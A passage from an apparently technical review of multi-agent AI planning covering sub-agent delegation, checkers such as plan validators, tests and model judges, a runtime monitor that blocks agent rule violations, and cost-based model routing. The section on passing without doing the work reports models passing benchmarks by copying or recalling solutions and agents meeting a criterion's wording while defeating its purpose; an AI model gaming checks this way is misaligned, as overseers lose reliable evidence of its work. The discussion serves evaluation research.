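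The last cause is the lack of a validation step. Independent teams did worse than a single agent on four of the six sets. Their contradiction rate was 16.8 per cent, against 9.1 per cent for centralised teams, whose planner could cross-check the outputs before combining them. One would expect this if checks keep errors from spreading. But error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success once the analysis included the other measures. The independent teams were also a weak comparison, because the program only joined their three outputs together, and even a simple vote might have done better.

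Kim and colleagues used these measurements to fit a formula that correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87 per cent of configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. The formula did worse with newer models. It predicted that the hybrid would be best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on web research, but another kind of team did better in each case.

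### When a split repays its cost

One model can also split a problem and solve the pieces itself, either within a single answer or through a separate call for each piece. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six such methods on mathematics, coding, writing and reading. Most of its tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but how cost and benefit varied with the task is still informative.

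On school mathematics, reasoning step by step in one call scored 93.5 per cent. Splitting the problem into a dependency graph and solving each piece separately scored 90.8 per cent and used about four times as many tokens. On a task that asks for a story containing the answers to five trivia questions, splitting raised the score from 49.6 to 64.3 per cent. If it also used four times as many tokens there, the 14.7-point gain took three extra calls' worth of tokens per problem, or about 20 calls' worth for each additional correct answer. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer would spoil a mould worth €90,000, but excessive for a draft email.

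Liu and colleagues therefore let the model choose a method for each problem. It tries that method, rates its confidence in the result from 0 to 1, and switches to another method if the rating is below 0.7, up to three times. About 85 per cent of the final answers came from methods that call the model only once. On a set of coding problems, this procedure scored 88.6 per cent and used 846 tokens per problem, while starting with a random method scored 87.2 per cent and used 2,782. The scores differ by only two or three problems, so the clear gain is the lower token use. A planner can avoid a lot of work by trying the whole problem first and splitting it only if the attempt fails a check, as long as the attempt has no irreversible effects.

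### Delegating to sub-agents in 2026

Current coding tools let the main agent decide when to start sub-agents. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents make this decision, using 166 tasks from settings such as online shops, stock markets and course administration. Annotators judged that delegation should help on 89 of the tasks and that the main agent could do the other 77 efficiently alone. For the 89 tasks, they also wrote reference plans showing when to delegate, what to delegate, and which kind of sub-agent to use.

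Ding and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to compare four versions. The first had a few general sub-agents, and the second had specialists such as a financial analyst and a report builder. The third had the general sub-agents but was required to call a planning sub-agent first. The fourth was given the annotators' plan. The last three columns of the table convert the published scores into ratios, where 1 means a tie with a single agent.

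| Version | Didn't delegate when useful | Delegated when unnecessary | Success | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sub-agents | 52.8% | 9.0% | 0.95 | 1.04 | 2.2 |
| Specialist sub-agents | 16.8% | 57.1% | 1.02 | 1.08 | 2.0 |
| Must plan first | 15.7% | 61.0% | 0.92 | 1.38 | 2.4 |
| Given the annotators' plan | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3.2 |

The success figures here cover only tasks on which the agent delegated, and the step and cost figures cover only the delegated tasks it completed. Each row therefore describes a somewhat different set of tasks.

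Making the agent plan first stopped it from missing chances to delegate, but it then delegated on 61 per cent of the tasks that didn't need it. It succeeded less often than a single agent, took more steps and cost more than twice as much. An agent that has just written a list of sub-tasks probably tends to delegate them, whether or not that helps. Only one model ran this version, so a model that judges its own plans better might get better results.

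The bottom row is harder to dismiss because delegation was almost perfect. The agent took about 13 per cent fewer steps, but it succeeded no more often and cost over three times as much. The annotators had designed their plans for parallel work and to keep long reading material out of the main agent's context, so the plans made the agent faster.

Ding and colleagues then gave the specialist sub-agents to eight models. Kimi K3 solved 10.2 percentage points more tasks than it did alone and cost $0.40 less per task. Qwen3.8-Max gained as much but cost $1.00 more per task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded less often with sub-agents and cost more; Sol's cost rose by $4.20 per task. Sol delegated on 93.5 per cent of the tasks that needed no delegation. The tests may have favoured Kimi K3 because they ran on Kimi Code, a harness from the same maker.

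Comparing individual runs gives another reason for caution. Ding and colleagues found 625 cases in which the version with sub-agents did better than the single agent and 703 in which it did worse. The main agent had delegated nothing in 305 of the 625 and 254 of the 703. Sub-agents can't have directly caused the differences in those cases, so many of the differences must come from the altered instructions or from ordinary variation between runs.

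### Where splits go wrong

The clearest evidence on faulty plans concerns lost constraints. Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues (2026), in *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures*, looked for plans that would fail even if every worker carried them out perfectly. They studied 80 cases in which a system answered a question in English but failed on the same question in another language, such as Igbo or Bengali. In each case, the plan had lost or changed part of the request: a person or thing, a source, a date, the required operations or the form of the answer.

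One user asked which dish was on a restaurant's menu on 22 March 2021 but not on 21 April. The plan used the 20 April menu for the comparison, and the result was six dishes instead of one. Another user asked for the latest year written in an image on a web page. Under the plan, a worker searched the whole page for dates and found 2008, but the latest year in the image was 1927. In both cases, a worker could follow its instructions exactly, pass any check based on them, and still give the wrong answer.

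As a remedy, Pahuja and colleagues had a model list the five kinds of information before planning began, and gave the list to the planner and its sub-agents. With GPT-5-mini, average accuracy across eleven languages rose from 24.9 to 30.5 per cent. With Mistral Large 3, results on English questions improved by 9.7 points, so the method does more than repair bad translations. Results on the hardest questions didn't improve on average. The list preserves what the user said, but the planner still has to find the right sequence of reasoning itself.

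A split can also make the pieces too small or too large. The Minecraft team's inventory check was too small to be worth a message. Ding and colleagues count 124 cases in which needless delegation raised the cost of a task that still succeeded. Pieces that are too large are harder to recognise because the result looks like an ordinary failure by the worker.

The third fault is missing context. Kim and colleagues recorded how often agents overlooked something the work had already established. The rate was 24.1 per cent for independent agents and 8.3 per cent for centralised teams, where the planner saw everyone's findings. A single agent's rate was between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent, so keeping everything in one session doesn't ensure that the model uses it.

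### Does a better model need the structure?

The argument for giving all the work to a single agent starts from this loss of context. An agent with the complete record can do at least as well as one with a summary, provided it uses the record well, because it could write the summary itself and ignore the rest. It also keeps the reasons for its earlier decisions, which are hard to pass on in full. By this argument, apart from saving time through parallel work, splitting helps only because models use long records badly or can't fit them in their context, and both problems shrink as models improve.

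A required structure, such as a planning step or a fixed set of roles, doesn't improve as models do, and it guards against faults that later models may not have. A capable agent can still split the work when it sees a reason to, so it loses nothing without the requirement. It may also need to split work less often, now that the leading models can reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week.

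Some of the evidence supports this view. Kim and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mingyan Gao and others, who found that teams help less as models improve and that the best single models often beat them. Other support comes from the 45 per cent ceiling, the losses of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 when they could use sub-agents, and the poor results of planning first.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything, so its losses may be due more to poor judgement about when to split than to splitting having no benefit. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, also 2026 models, both gained from splitting. In 41 of the cases that Ding and colleagues examined, parallel sub-agents succeeded where a single agent failed, because the work was too large for one agent's context. Each agent in those tests had a context limit of 128,000 tokens, and some of the single agents might have succeeded with a larger one.

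Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of splitting and checking separately in *OneDayAgent*. They gave GLM-5.2, another 2026 model, 104 everyday jobs, such as editing a slide deck using facts and pictures from the web. The system could split a job into up to six sub-tasks and do them in order. It could also check the finished product against the original request and repair it. A language model scored the results using detailed marking schemes.

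| Version | Average score | Jobs with full marks | Minutes per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 52 | 27.6 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 54 | 38.1 |
| Checking only | 0.804 | 51 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 58 | 53.6 |

Splitting helped a current model, which suggests that such structure is still useful. But a final check helped just as much and added about two minutes, compared with ten for splitting. Adding splitting to the check raised the score by only 0.017, which could easily be chance with 104 jobs, and nearly doubled the time. The agent with neither aid beat the full system on 12 jobs. For jobs of this size, the check is the better first addition when time is limited.

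The check missed faults in many products. It accepted 101 of the 104 products in the full system, six of them after repairs. Only 58 earned full marks, so at least 43 of the accepted products had some fault.

The current evidence against imposed structure is strongest against fixed rules about when and how to split a task. It is weaker against splitting itself, which still helps when the parts are independent or the task would not fit in one agent's context. A planner also has reasons to split work that these scores don't measure, such as limiting what each worker may do or giving a decision to the person accountable for it.

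### Short tasks with known answers

The tasks in all these experiments were short because someone had to be able to grade them. The finance questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. Ding and colleagues stopped their agents after two hours, as did Zheng and colleagues. The work was entirely digital, and no sub-task went to a person. None of the tasks involved waiting for a foundry's quote, measuring a casting or revising a plan because a supplier had closed.

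Longer projects could change the comparison in either direction. A ten-year grid plan contains far more than one agent can keep track of, which favours splitting. But splitting it also creates more interfaces between sub-tasks, and errors from a lost constraint have more time to spread before anyone notices. These results can't show which effect is larger.

The marking schemes and test suites also let researchers measure how often a single agent succeeds, which is 35 per cent of the time on financial questions and 57 per cent in Minecraft. A company redesigning a pump has no such figure for its own problem, so it can't tell whether a single agent would score above or below the 45 per cent ceiling. It could get a rough figure by testing a single agent on several past redesigns whose outcomes its engineers know, and then give the same ones to a team for comparison.

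## How well solvers, tests and model judges catch errors

A new design has no known outcome to check against, so the planner depends on its checkers. A pass from one kind of checker can be much stronger evidence that the design is sound than a pass from another.

### What a pass guarantees

The table ranks six kinds of checker by how much a pass guarantees, starting with the strongest.

| Checker | What a pass means | What it can miss | Main cost |
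|---|---|---|---|
| Proof tool or plan validator | The output obeys every written rule | Anything the rules leave out or get wrong | Writing the rules in a formal language |
| Solver | The answer meets every constraint in the model | A missing or wrong constraint | Writing the model; sometimes long run times |
| Simulation | The criterion held in the cases someone ran | Other cases, and effects the simulation leaves out | Building the simulation and running it |
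| Test suite | The output gave the expected results on the tests | Faults that the tests don't trigger | Writing the tests; running them is cheap |
| Model judge | A language model found no fault | Mistakes it shares with the worker | One or more model calls per output |
| Expert review | A person found no fault | Details, especially in long or repetitive work | Hours of skilled time |

A check that proves more isn't always more useful. An expert's approval proves nothing, but an expert may be the only checker who notices that the criterion is wrong.

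A plan validator replays a plan one action at a time. VAL, a validator commonly used in automated planning research, reads a file that lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. If a plan unloads a parcel in London while the truck is still in Paris, VAL rejects it at that step. It also checks that the last step reaches the goal. A proof tool can cover every path through a branching plan, including untested ones, but it sometimes runs out of time before reaching a result.

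A solver is reliable only within its model, as in the earlier example where it allocated 18 transformers from a stock of 10. Simulations and tests have the further weakness of covering only some cases. In a network with 500 lines, a simulation needs 500 runs to check the loss of any one line, but 124,750 runs to check the loss of any two. At a minute per run, checking every pair would take one computer about 87 days. Similarly, if a program fails on one input in 1,000, 100 random tests will miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time.

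### A model proposes and critics object

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, designed a planning method that relies on the strongest checkers available. It works as a loop:

1. A language model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. A translator, often the same model, converts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
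3. Hard critics check correctness, such as the order of actions, the timing and the use of resources. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and can be language models.
4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, it goes to the user. Otherwise, a controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

A critic may only reject a plan, or it may also list one or all of the errors or suggest a repair. If the hard critics are sound, every plan the loop outputs is correct by their rules. But the loop may never output a plan, because that depends on the model eventually proposing a good one.

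Kambhampati and colleagues have an expert help write the rules once for each field and a user clarify the request once for each problem. They avoid having people prompt the model repeatedly because this takes too much of people's time, and because someone who keeps objecting until the plan looks right may be supplying the answer.

Early results showed how much critics mattered. GPT-4 on its own produced a correct plan for only about 12 per cent of a set of standard planning problems. On PlanBench, a benchmark that includes puzzles about restacking blocks, GPT-4o solved 35.5 per cent of the block puzzles, and none when the researchers gave the actions misleading names. With objections from VAL, accuracy reached 82 per cent on the block puzzles within 15 rounds and 70 per cent on delivery problems. It reached only about 10 per cent on the puzzles with misleading names, because the model rarely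 proposed anything close to a valid plan.

The loop also helped with travel planning, where a plan has to satisfy a budget, opening times and the traveller's wishes. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best earlier methods produced plans that passed 0.7 per cent of the time. The loop raised pass rates about sixfold with at most ten rounds, but most plans still failed because the starting rate was so low.

### Can a model check its own plan?

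It would take much less effort if the model could do the critics' work. Many researchers expected this to succeed because checking an answer usually takes less computation than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues object that this difference applies to algorithms, and would not make checking easier for a model that mostly recalls text resembling the right answer.

In tests on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the dots of a network so that no two linked dots match, GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes produced a correct colouring, failed to recognise it and moved on to a wrong one. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) adds that models look like better critics on tasks such as essay writing, where nobody can write a sound checker to expose their mistakes.

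*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with models from October 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8 per cent of small block puzzles at first and 89.3 per cent after repeatedly criticising and revising its plans without outside help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68 to 89.5 per cent. A majority vote among five critiques brought Gemini's results close to those with a perfect checker.

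The wording of the request probably explains much of the difference. Bohnet and colleagues gave the model the rules for each action and told it to go through the plan in order, check that each action was allowed, and write down the resulting state. VAL follows the same procedure more reliably. Their result is good evidence that a model can check its own work when the rules are complete and explicit, which is also when a sound checker is easiest to build. Even then, accuracy on harder delivery problems rose only from 18.9 to 32.8 per cent, and Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, didn't improve at all on the block puzzles.

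Newer models can plan, at least on formal puzzles, despite earlier claims that they couldn't. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner 234, GPT-5 205 and GPT-3.5 none. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averages about 97 per cent on PlanBench, with or without extra planning agents.

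The validator is still necessary because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in another, where an older conventional planner solved 34. The conventional planners also typically needed only seconds on a single processor core, so a formally specified sub-task should probably go to one of them first.

In travel planning, meeting all of a traveller's needs remains difficult. *TriFlow* (2025) produced passing plans for 91.1 per cent of the validation trips in the benchmark where GPT-3.5-Turbo had managed 0.7 per cent. It used GPT-4o in a staged process with up to eight rounds of refinement. But in *TREK* (2026), a more demanding test, GPT-5.6 produced a fully acceptable trip for only 46.2 per cent of 533 solvable requests. The model avoided invented facts in 94.9 per cent of cases, and 86.3 per cent of its trips were physically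 possible, but it met all the traveller's stated and implied needs only 50.7 per cent of the time. Sound checks are also hardest to write for those needs.

### Checks that the planner writes

In LLM-Modulo, people approve the critics' rules once for each field. A planner that gets a new kind of problem every day may have no such rules ready. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system whose planner writes the checks itself, along with the sub-tasks. VeriMAP uses short Python tests where possible and otherwise gives written instructions to a model judge. It used about 14 Python checks for each hard programming task, but relied almost entirely on judges for questions about news articles.

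A sub-task passes only if it passes every check. After a failure, the worker sees the error message or the judge's explanation and tries again, for up to three attempts by default. If the sub-task still fails, the planner reads the record and writes a new plan.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as both worker and judge. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

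| System | News questions | Short programs | Hard programs | School maths | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4.1 agent | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Split, no checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Split, general judge | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |
| VeriMAP, no replanning | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |

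The planner's own checks outperformed a general judge by about 12 points on each of the two hardest sets. Most of that advantage came from replanning, which added more than 9 points on each set. With the general judge, replanning added nothing on hard programs, probably because the judge so rarely flagged a problem.

VeriMAP's gains over a single GPT-4.1 agent were mostly small. On hard programming tasks, the 4-point difference amounts to three tasks out of 74. Results varied with other planners. With o3 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 68.4 per cent on olympiad problems, compared with 58.6 per cent for a single o3 agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it scored 64.6 per cent on the news questions, compared with 84.4 per cent for a single agent. All these models are now old.

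One olympiad problem shows how a specific check can help. It asks for a value of x that never solves this equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

Solving the equation for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so a worker may give both as answers. The original equation becomes 16 = 0 at x = 2, which is never true, but it becomes 0 = 0 at x = −2, which is true for every *a*, so −2 is wrong. The general judge received only the preceding step and accepted both values. In VeriMAP, the final step also received the original equation and a Python test that caught the error, and the worker corrected its answer on the next attempt.

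Most of the errors left in final answers had passed the systems' checks. Xu and colleagues report how often each system accepted wrong work or rejected correct work, apparently as shares of all tasks. If so, 58.8 per cent of VeriMAP's olympiad answers were wrong and it accepted nearly all of them (55.4 per cent of all answers), so only about 42 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. On hard programming tasks, it accepted about two-fifths of the wrong answers and rejected about half of the correct ones.

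These figures show that a pass isn't strong evidence of a correct answer on a problem that the planner's workers usually get wrong, which also follows from the earlier formula for accepted outputs. The checks may still have been useful. The system retries until an output passes, so the errors that the checks catch tend to disappear from the final outputs, while the ones they miss remain.

### Proving a plan before it runs

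VeriMAP checks each output after the work is done, which is too late to stop a worker from wrongly cancelling a flight. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan before any tool runs, then checks each action just before it happens.

In Soteria, a language model turns a company's written policies and tool descriptions into formal rules, which people review clause by clause. Standard procedures, such as cancelling or refunding a booking, become reusable sub-plans. Each sub-plan has an assume-guarantee contract, so the planner can use it without examining its internal steps.

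The planner writes its plan in a small programming language, and a proof tool called Dafny checks that every tool call receives valid inputs, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policies. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The policy also requires checking that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. The plan omits this check, so Dafny rejects it, and the planner receives the reason and repairs the plan. After eight failed repairs, Soteria uses the plan that satisfied the most checks.

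The agent that carries out the plan can still depart from it, so a monitor compares every proposed action with the rules and blocks violations. The plan then shows the agent another way to continue. Planning ahead also covers duties that a monitor can't enforce by blocking a single action. For example, one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and a monitor can't make the agent do that.

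He et al. tested four models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and file handling. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56 per cent for the best alternative. In retail, the figures were 90.4 and 46.5 per cent. No Soteria run broke a rule with any of the four models, whereas the alternatives broke rules in at least 7 per cent of tasks.

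The absence of violations is weaker evidence than the number of completed tasks, because the scoring used the same rules that the monitor enforces, whereas completion depends on the final state of the database or files. Opus completed 64 per cent of airline tasks without safeguards, including those where it broke a rule, and 88 per cent with Soteria. In file handling, however, completion fell from 30.2 to 18.6 per cent, although only 11.6 per cent of the runs without safeguards both completed the task and followed the rules.

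The next table shows what each component added for GPT-5.4-mini on the 50 airline tasks. Each row keeps everything from the row above.

| Version | Tasks completed | Completed with no violation | Runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan only | 54% | 44% | 74% |
| Proof added | 56% | 46% | 80% |
| Reusable sub-plans added | 54% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitor added | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The proof had a small effect, and the monitor accounted for most of the rest. A proof doesn't cover what happens once the agent stops following the plan. The experiment didn't test the monitor without a proved plan, so it can't show how much the plan helped agents recover from blocked actions. Reusable sub-plans made proofs easier to obtain. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without.

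Writing the rules took a few hours for each of the three areas. The cost per airline task for GPT-5.4-mini rose from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents, because Soteria made a new plan at every turn of the conversation. For Opus on file handling, where one plan was enough, the cost fell from 97 to 43 cents.

### When the criterion is wrong

Dafny can prove that a plan obeys a rule, but not that the rule matches what the company meant. The airline's policy on flown trips has three parts when written as a formula: a status check must come before every cancellation, it must concern the same reservation, and it must confirm that the customer hasn't flown. If a model leaves out the second part, Dafny would accept a plan that checks one reservation and cancels another. If it leaves out the third, Dafny would accept a plan that cancels a reservation even after the check shows that the customer has flown.

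A complete rule can also hold *vacuously*, as a contract does when its assumption is false. For example, an agent that never cancels anything obeys every rule about cancellations. He and colleagues therefore count completed tasks as well as violations. People had already reviewed the rules against the policies, but He and colleagues still had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing their results.

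Software tests have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent of the problems had serious faults. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set.

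In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so correct programs that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. One description listed a single mathematical bug to fix, but its tests also checked two others.

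Three experts independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set, but faults remained. Expert review therefore doesn't guarantee that a test is sound, at least when the experts judge the test by reading it. The faults became much easier to see once strong models had repeatedly failed the same problems.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken, while engineers judged 249 to be broken. The engineers looked only at tasks the filter had picked out, so they may have missed other broken tasks.

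Tests that accept bad work are more dangerous for a planner than tests that reject good work, which have received most of the attention. The first audit was unlikely to find many tests that accept bad work, because it looked at problems that a model often failed. In the second audit, engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks was weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass.

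### Models as judges

The agents in that audit could run the tests and read the surrounding code. Their labels for the faults overlapped with the engineers' in 74 per cent of cases, which is useful for a first pass. The agents differed most from the engineers over weak tests, which make a checker too lenient. They were least likely to notice this kind of error, and named it as the main fault in only 4.1 per cent of tasks.

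Judges that lacked such tools or detailed criteria did worse. VeriMAP's general judge had tools but no criterion beyond the original instruction, and it appears to have accepted every wrong answer on the hard programming tasks. In the Soteria experiments, one alternative used a model to approve each action. With Opus 4.6 on airline tasks, there were 11 violations both with and without this judge. With GPT-5.4-mini on file handling, the judge cut violations from 42 to 16, but the share of tasks completed fell from 11.6 to 4.7 per cent.

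In both studies, the judge and the worker used the same model. The judge may have tended to miss the same errors the worker made, or favoured answers that resembled its own. Neither study tested a different model as the judge, so the results can't separate these causes from the judge simply being poor at finding errors.

It therefore makes sense to give a model judge only the questions that rules can't settle. *TripScore* (2025), another test of travel planning, first checks whether a plan has the right format and makes practical sense, and uses Gemini 3 Flash only for more subjective qualities. For the pump housing, a model could judge whether the service instructions are clear.

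### Passing without doing the work

A worker can also satisfy the wording of a criterion while defeating its purpose. For example, if the pump's service procedure may have at most eight steps, an agent with a ten-step procedure can pass by joining steps together, but the mechanic still has to do the same work. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, since it may just be fixing the error described in the error message.

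Models sometimes pass benchmark tests by copying a solution or remembering details of it. Such a solution may work perfectly well, but the pass is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new problem. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. In its audit of the older set, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a setting it remembered from the software's release notes. The tests required that setting, but the task description didn't mention it.

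One remedy is to hide the tests from the worker. A worker that sees every test can fit its output to those cases, and feedback after each failure gradually reveals the tests. A planner can use some tests for feedback and keep others for the final decision. It should still give the worker all the requirements, because a hidden test can otherwise enforce something nobody asked for, as in the `get_annotation` case.

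The planner can also have someone else write the criteria. In VeriMAP, the same model writes the instructions and the checks, so if it misreads the request, both will contain the mistake. A second author who sees only the original request is less likely to make the same mistake. This works best if the second author is a person or a different model. Any disagreement between the two versions is a good reason to ask the user what they meant.

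Neither remedy shows how many errors still get through. The planner can measure this by planting errors and counting how many the checker finds, which software engineers call *mutation testing*. Xu and colleagues' list of errors could be a starting point, although they used it to train a planner. It includes off-by-one limits, wrong default values, mixed-up data types and missing preparation steps.

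Measuring a checker's miss rate reliably takes many planted errors. If a checker misses 5 out of 50, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, the planner has to plant about 300 errors and see the checker catch them all. A script that checks thousands of parts can do this easily, but an expert would need weeks. The estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones, so the company should add every real error it later discovers to the set.

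## Routing sub-tasks among models

A checker's miss rate also helps decide which model should do the work, because a cheap model's extra mistakes matter less if the checker catches them. For each model, the planner can estimate

expected cost = price of the attempt + chance of failure × cost of a failure

and choose the model with the lowest result. A person can be part of the same comparison, usually at a higher price.

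Suppose a cheap worker model costs $1 per attempt and is right 90 per cent of the time, while a *frontier model*, one of the most capable available, costs $10 and is right 98 per cent of the time. If the checker catches every failure and a person then redoes the sub-task for $50, the average cost is $1 + 0.1 × $50 = $6 with the worker and $10 + 0.02 × $50 = $11 with the frontier model. If the checker misses every failure and each one causes $1,000 of damage, the averages are $101 and $30. The frontier model is cheaper overall when a failure costs more than $112.50.

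Most checkers fall between these extremes. The table includes a third option of trying the worker first and using the frontier model only if the worker's output fails the check.

| Wrong outputs the checker misses | Worker only | Frontier model only | Worker first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $11.00 | $3.00 |
| 5% | $10.75 | $11.95 | $8.80 |
| 10% | $15.50 | $12.90 | $14.51 |
| All | $101.00 | $30.00 | $101.00 |

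These figures hold if the check costs nothing, never rejects correct work and misses the same share of both models' errors. The worker must also fail every sub-task that the frontier model fails, so that the frontier model can correctly complete eight of every ten sub-tasks that the worker gets wrong. Under these conditions, trying the worker first is cheapest as long as the checker misses less than about 8 per cent of wrong outputs, so a company needs to measure its checker's miss rate to know which model to try first.

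### Choosing the model by role

The simplest way to route sub-tasks is to write a rule in advance. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses its strongest models to plan and generally uses faster, cheaper ones to carry out the work. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a test of this rule. Cursor published the test on 20 July 2026, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026). Groups of agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, in the programming language Rust, using its 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Lin graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, without telling the agents that this test existed.

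Four mixes of models scored between 73 and 85 per cent after four hours, and all eventually reached 100 per cent. The job cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, and $1,339 with Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own coding model, as worker. Almost all the saving came from the workers, which used most of the tokens in every run. Their cost fell from $9,373 to $411, while the planners' cost fell from about $1,190 to $930.

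Price per token can be a poor guide to total cost. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but planning with it cost slightly less because it used far fewer tokens. Its Composer workers then used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, and the whole run cost substantially more. Shorter plans may have left the workers with more to figure out, though one run isn't enough to establish that.

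Under the expected-cost rule, the extra $9,226 for GPT-5.5 is worth paying only if it reduces the expected cost of failure by more than that amount. If a faulty database would cost $1 million, the more expensive mix would have to lower the chance of failure by almost one percentage point. All four mixes passed the same test, but one run of each can't show whether the more expensive one reduces failures that much.

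All these figures come from Cursor, which has an interest in them because it sells Composer. Its maker also now belongs to SpaceX, as The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports, and Lin describes Grok 4.5, which filled both roles in another mix, as "our" model. Cursor had wanted to test GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model went into runaway spirals with prompts that the other models handled, and Lin's team had no time to adjust the prompts. A fixed rule that names "the strongest model" as planner may therefore fail when a new model becomes the strongest.

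### Trying the cheap model first and learning where to start

FrugalGPT (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) sends a question to one model after another, usually from cheapest to most expensive, and stops when a small scoring model rates an answer as reliable enough. *Route-and-Reason* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this for sub-tasks as an option in its system, R2-Reasoner. A strong model checks each output from a weaker one and corrects it if necessary. This limits the damage when a sub-task is assigned to a model that is too weak, but the checks add cost, and the strong model can miss errors, like any other model used as a judge.

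R2-Reasoner's main feature is a trained router. One small model splits the problem, and another assigns each sub-task to one of nine models, ranging from a tiny version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o. To produce training examples, Shao and colleagues searched for the cheapest assignment that still worked:

1. Rate each sub-task as easy, medium or hard, using the probabilities that a language model gives to its words.
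2. Give each one to a middle-sized model from the matching group, and solve the whole problem.
3. If the final answer is right, try smaller models. If it is wrong, try larger ones.
4. Stop after at most 20 tries and keep the assignment.

The router first learned to copy these assignments. Shao and colleagues then trained it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. Because the reward did not depend on price, the router could learn to keep costs down only from the copied examples.

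On maths problems, R2-Reasoner got 76.5 per cent right at a cost of 0.08 cents each. The most accurate alternative, which used GPT-4o throughout, got 63 per cent right at 9.97 cents. On short programming problems, R2-Reasoner scored 38 per cent at 1.16 cents, compared with 42 per cent at 4.45 cents for GPT-4o. An earlier router scored 41 per cent on the programming problems at 1.58 cents, so R2-Reasoner's advantage over it was small. Across four sets of tasks, Shao and colleagues report an average saving of 87 per cent compared with the most accurate alternative on each. That figure counts the four smallest models as free because they run on local machines, so a company that has to buy those machines would save less.

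The trained router chose the same model as the search for only 22 to 32 per cent of sub-tasks, up from 9 to 18 per cent before training. Reinforcement learning added little to this agreement on three of the four sets. The low agreement shows how hard it is to judge difficulty in advance, but the router's other choices were not necessarily wrong, since several models can often do the same sub-task.

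### Planners trained to call other models

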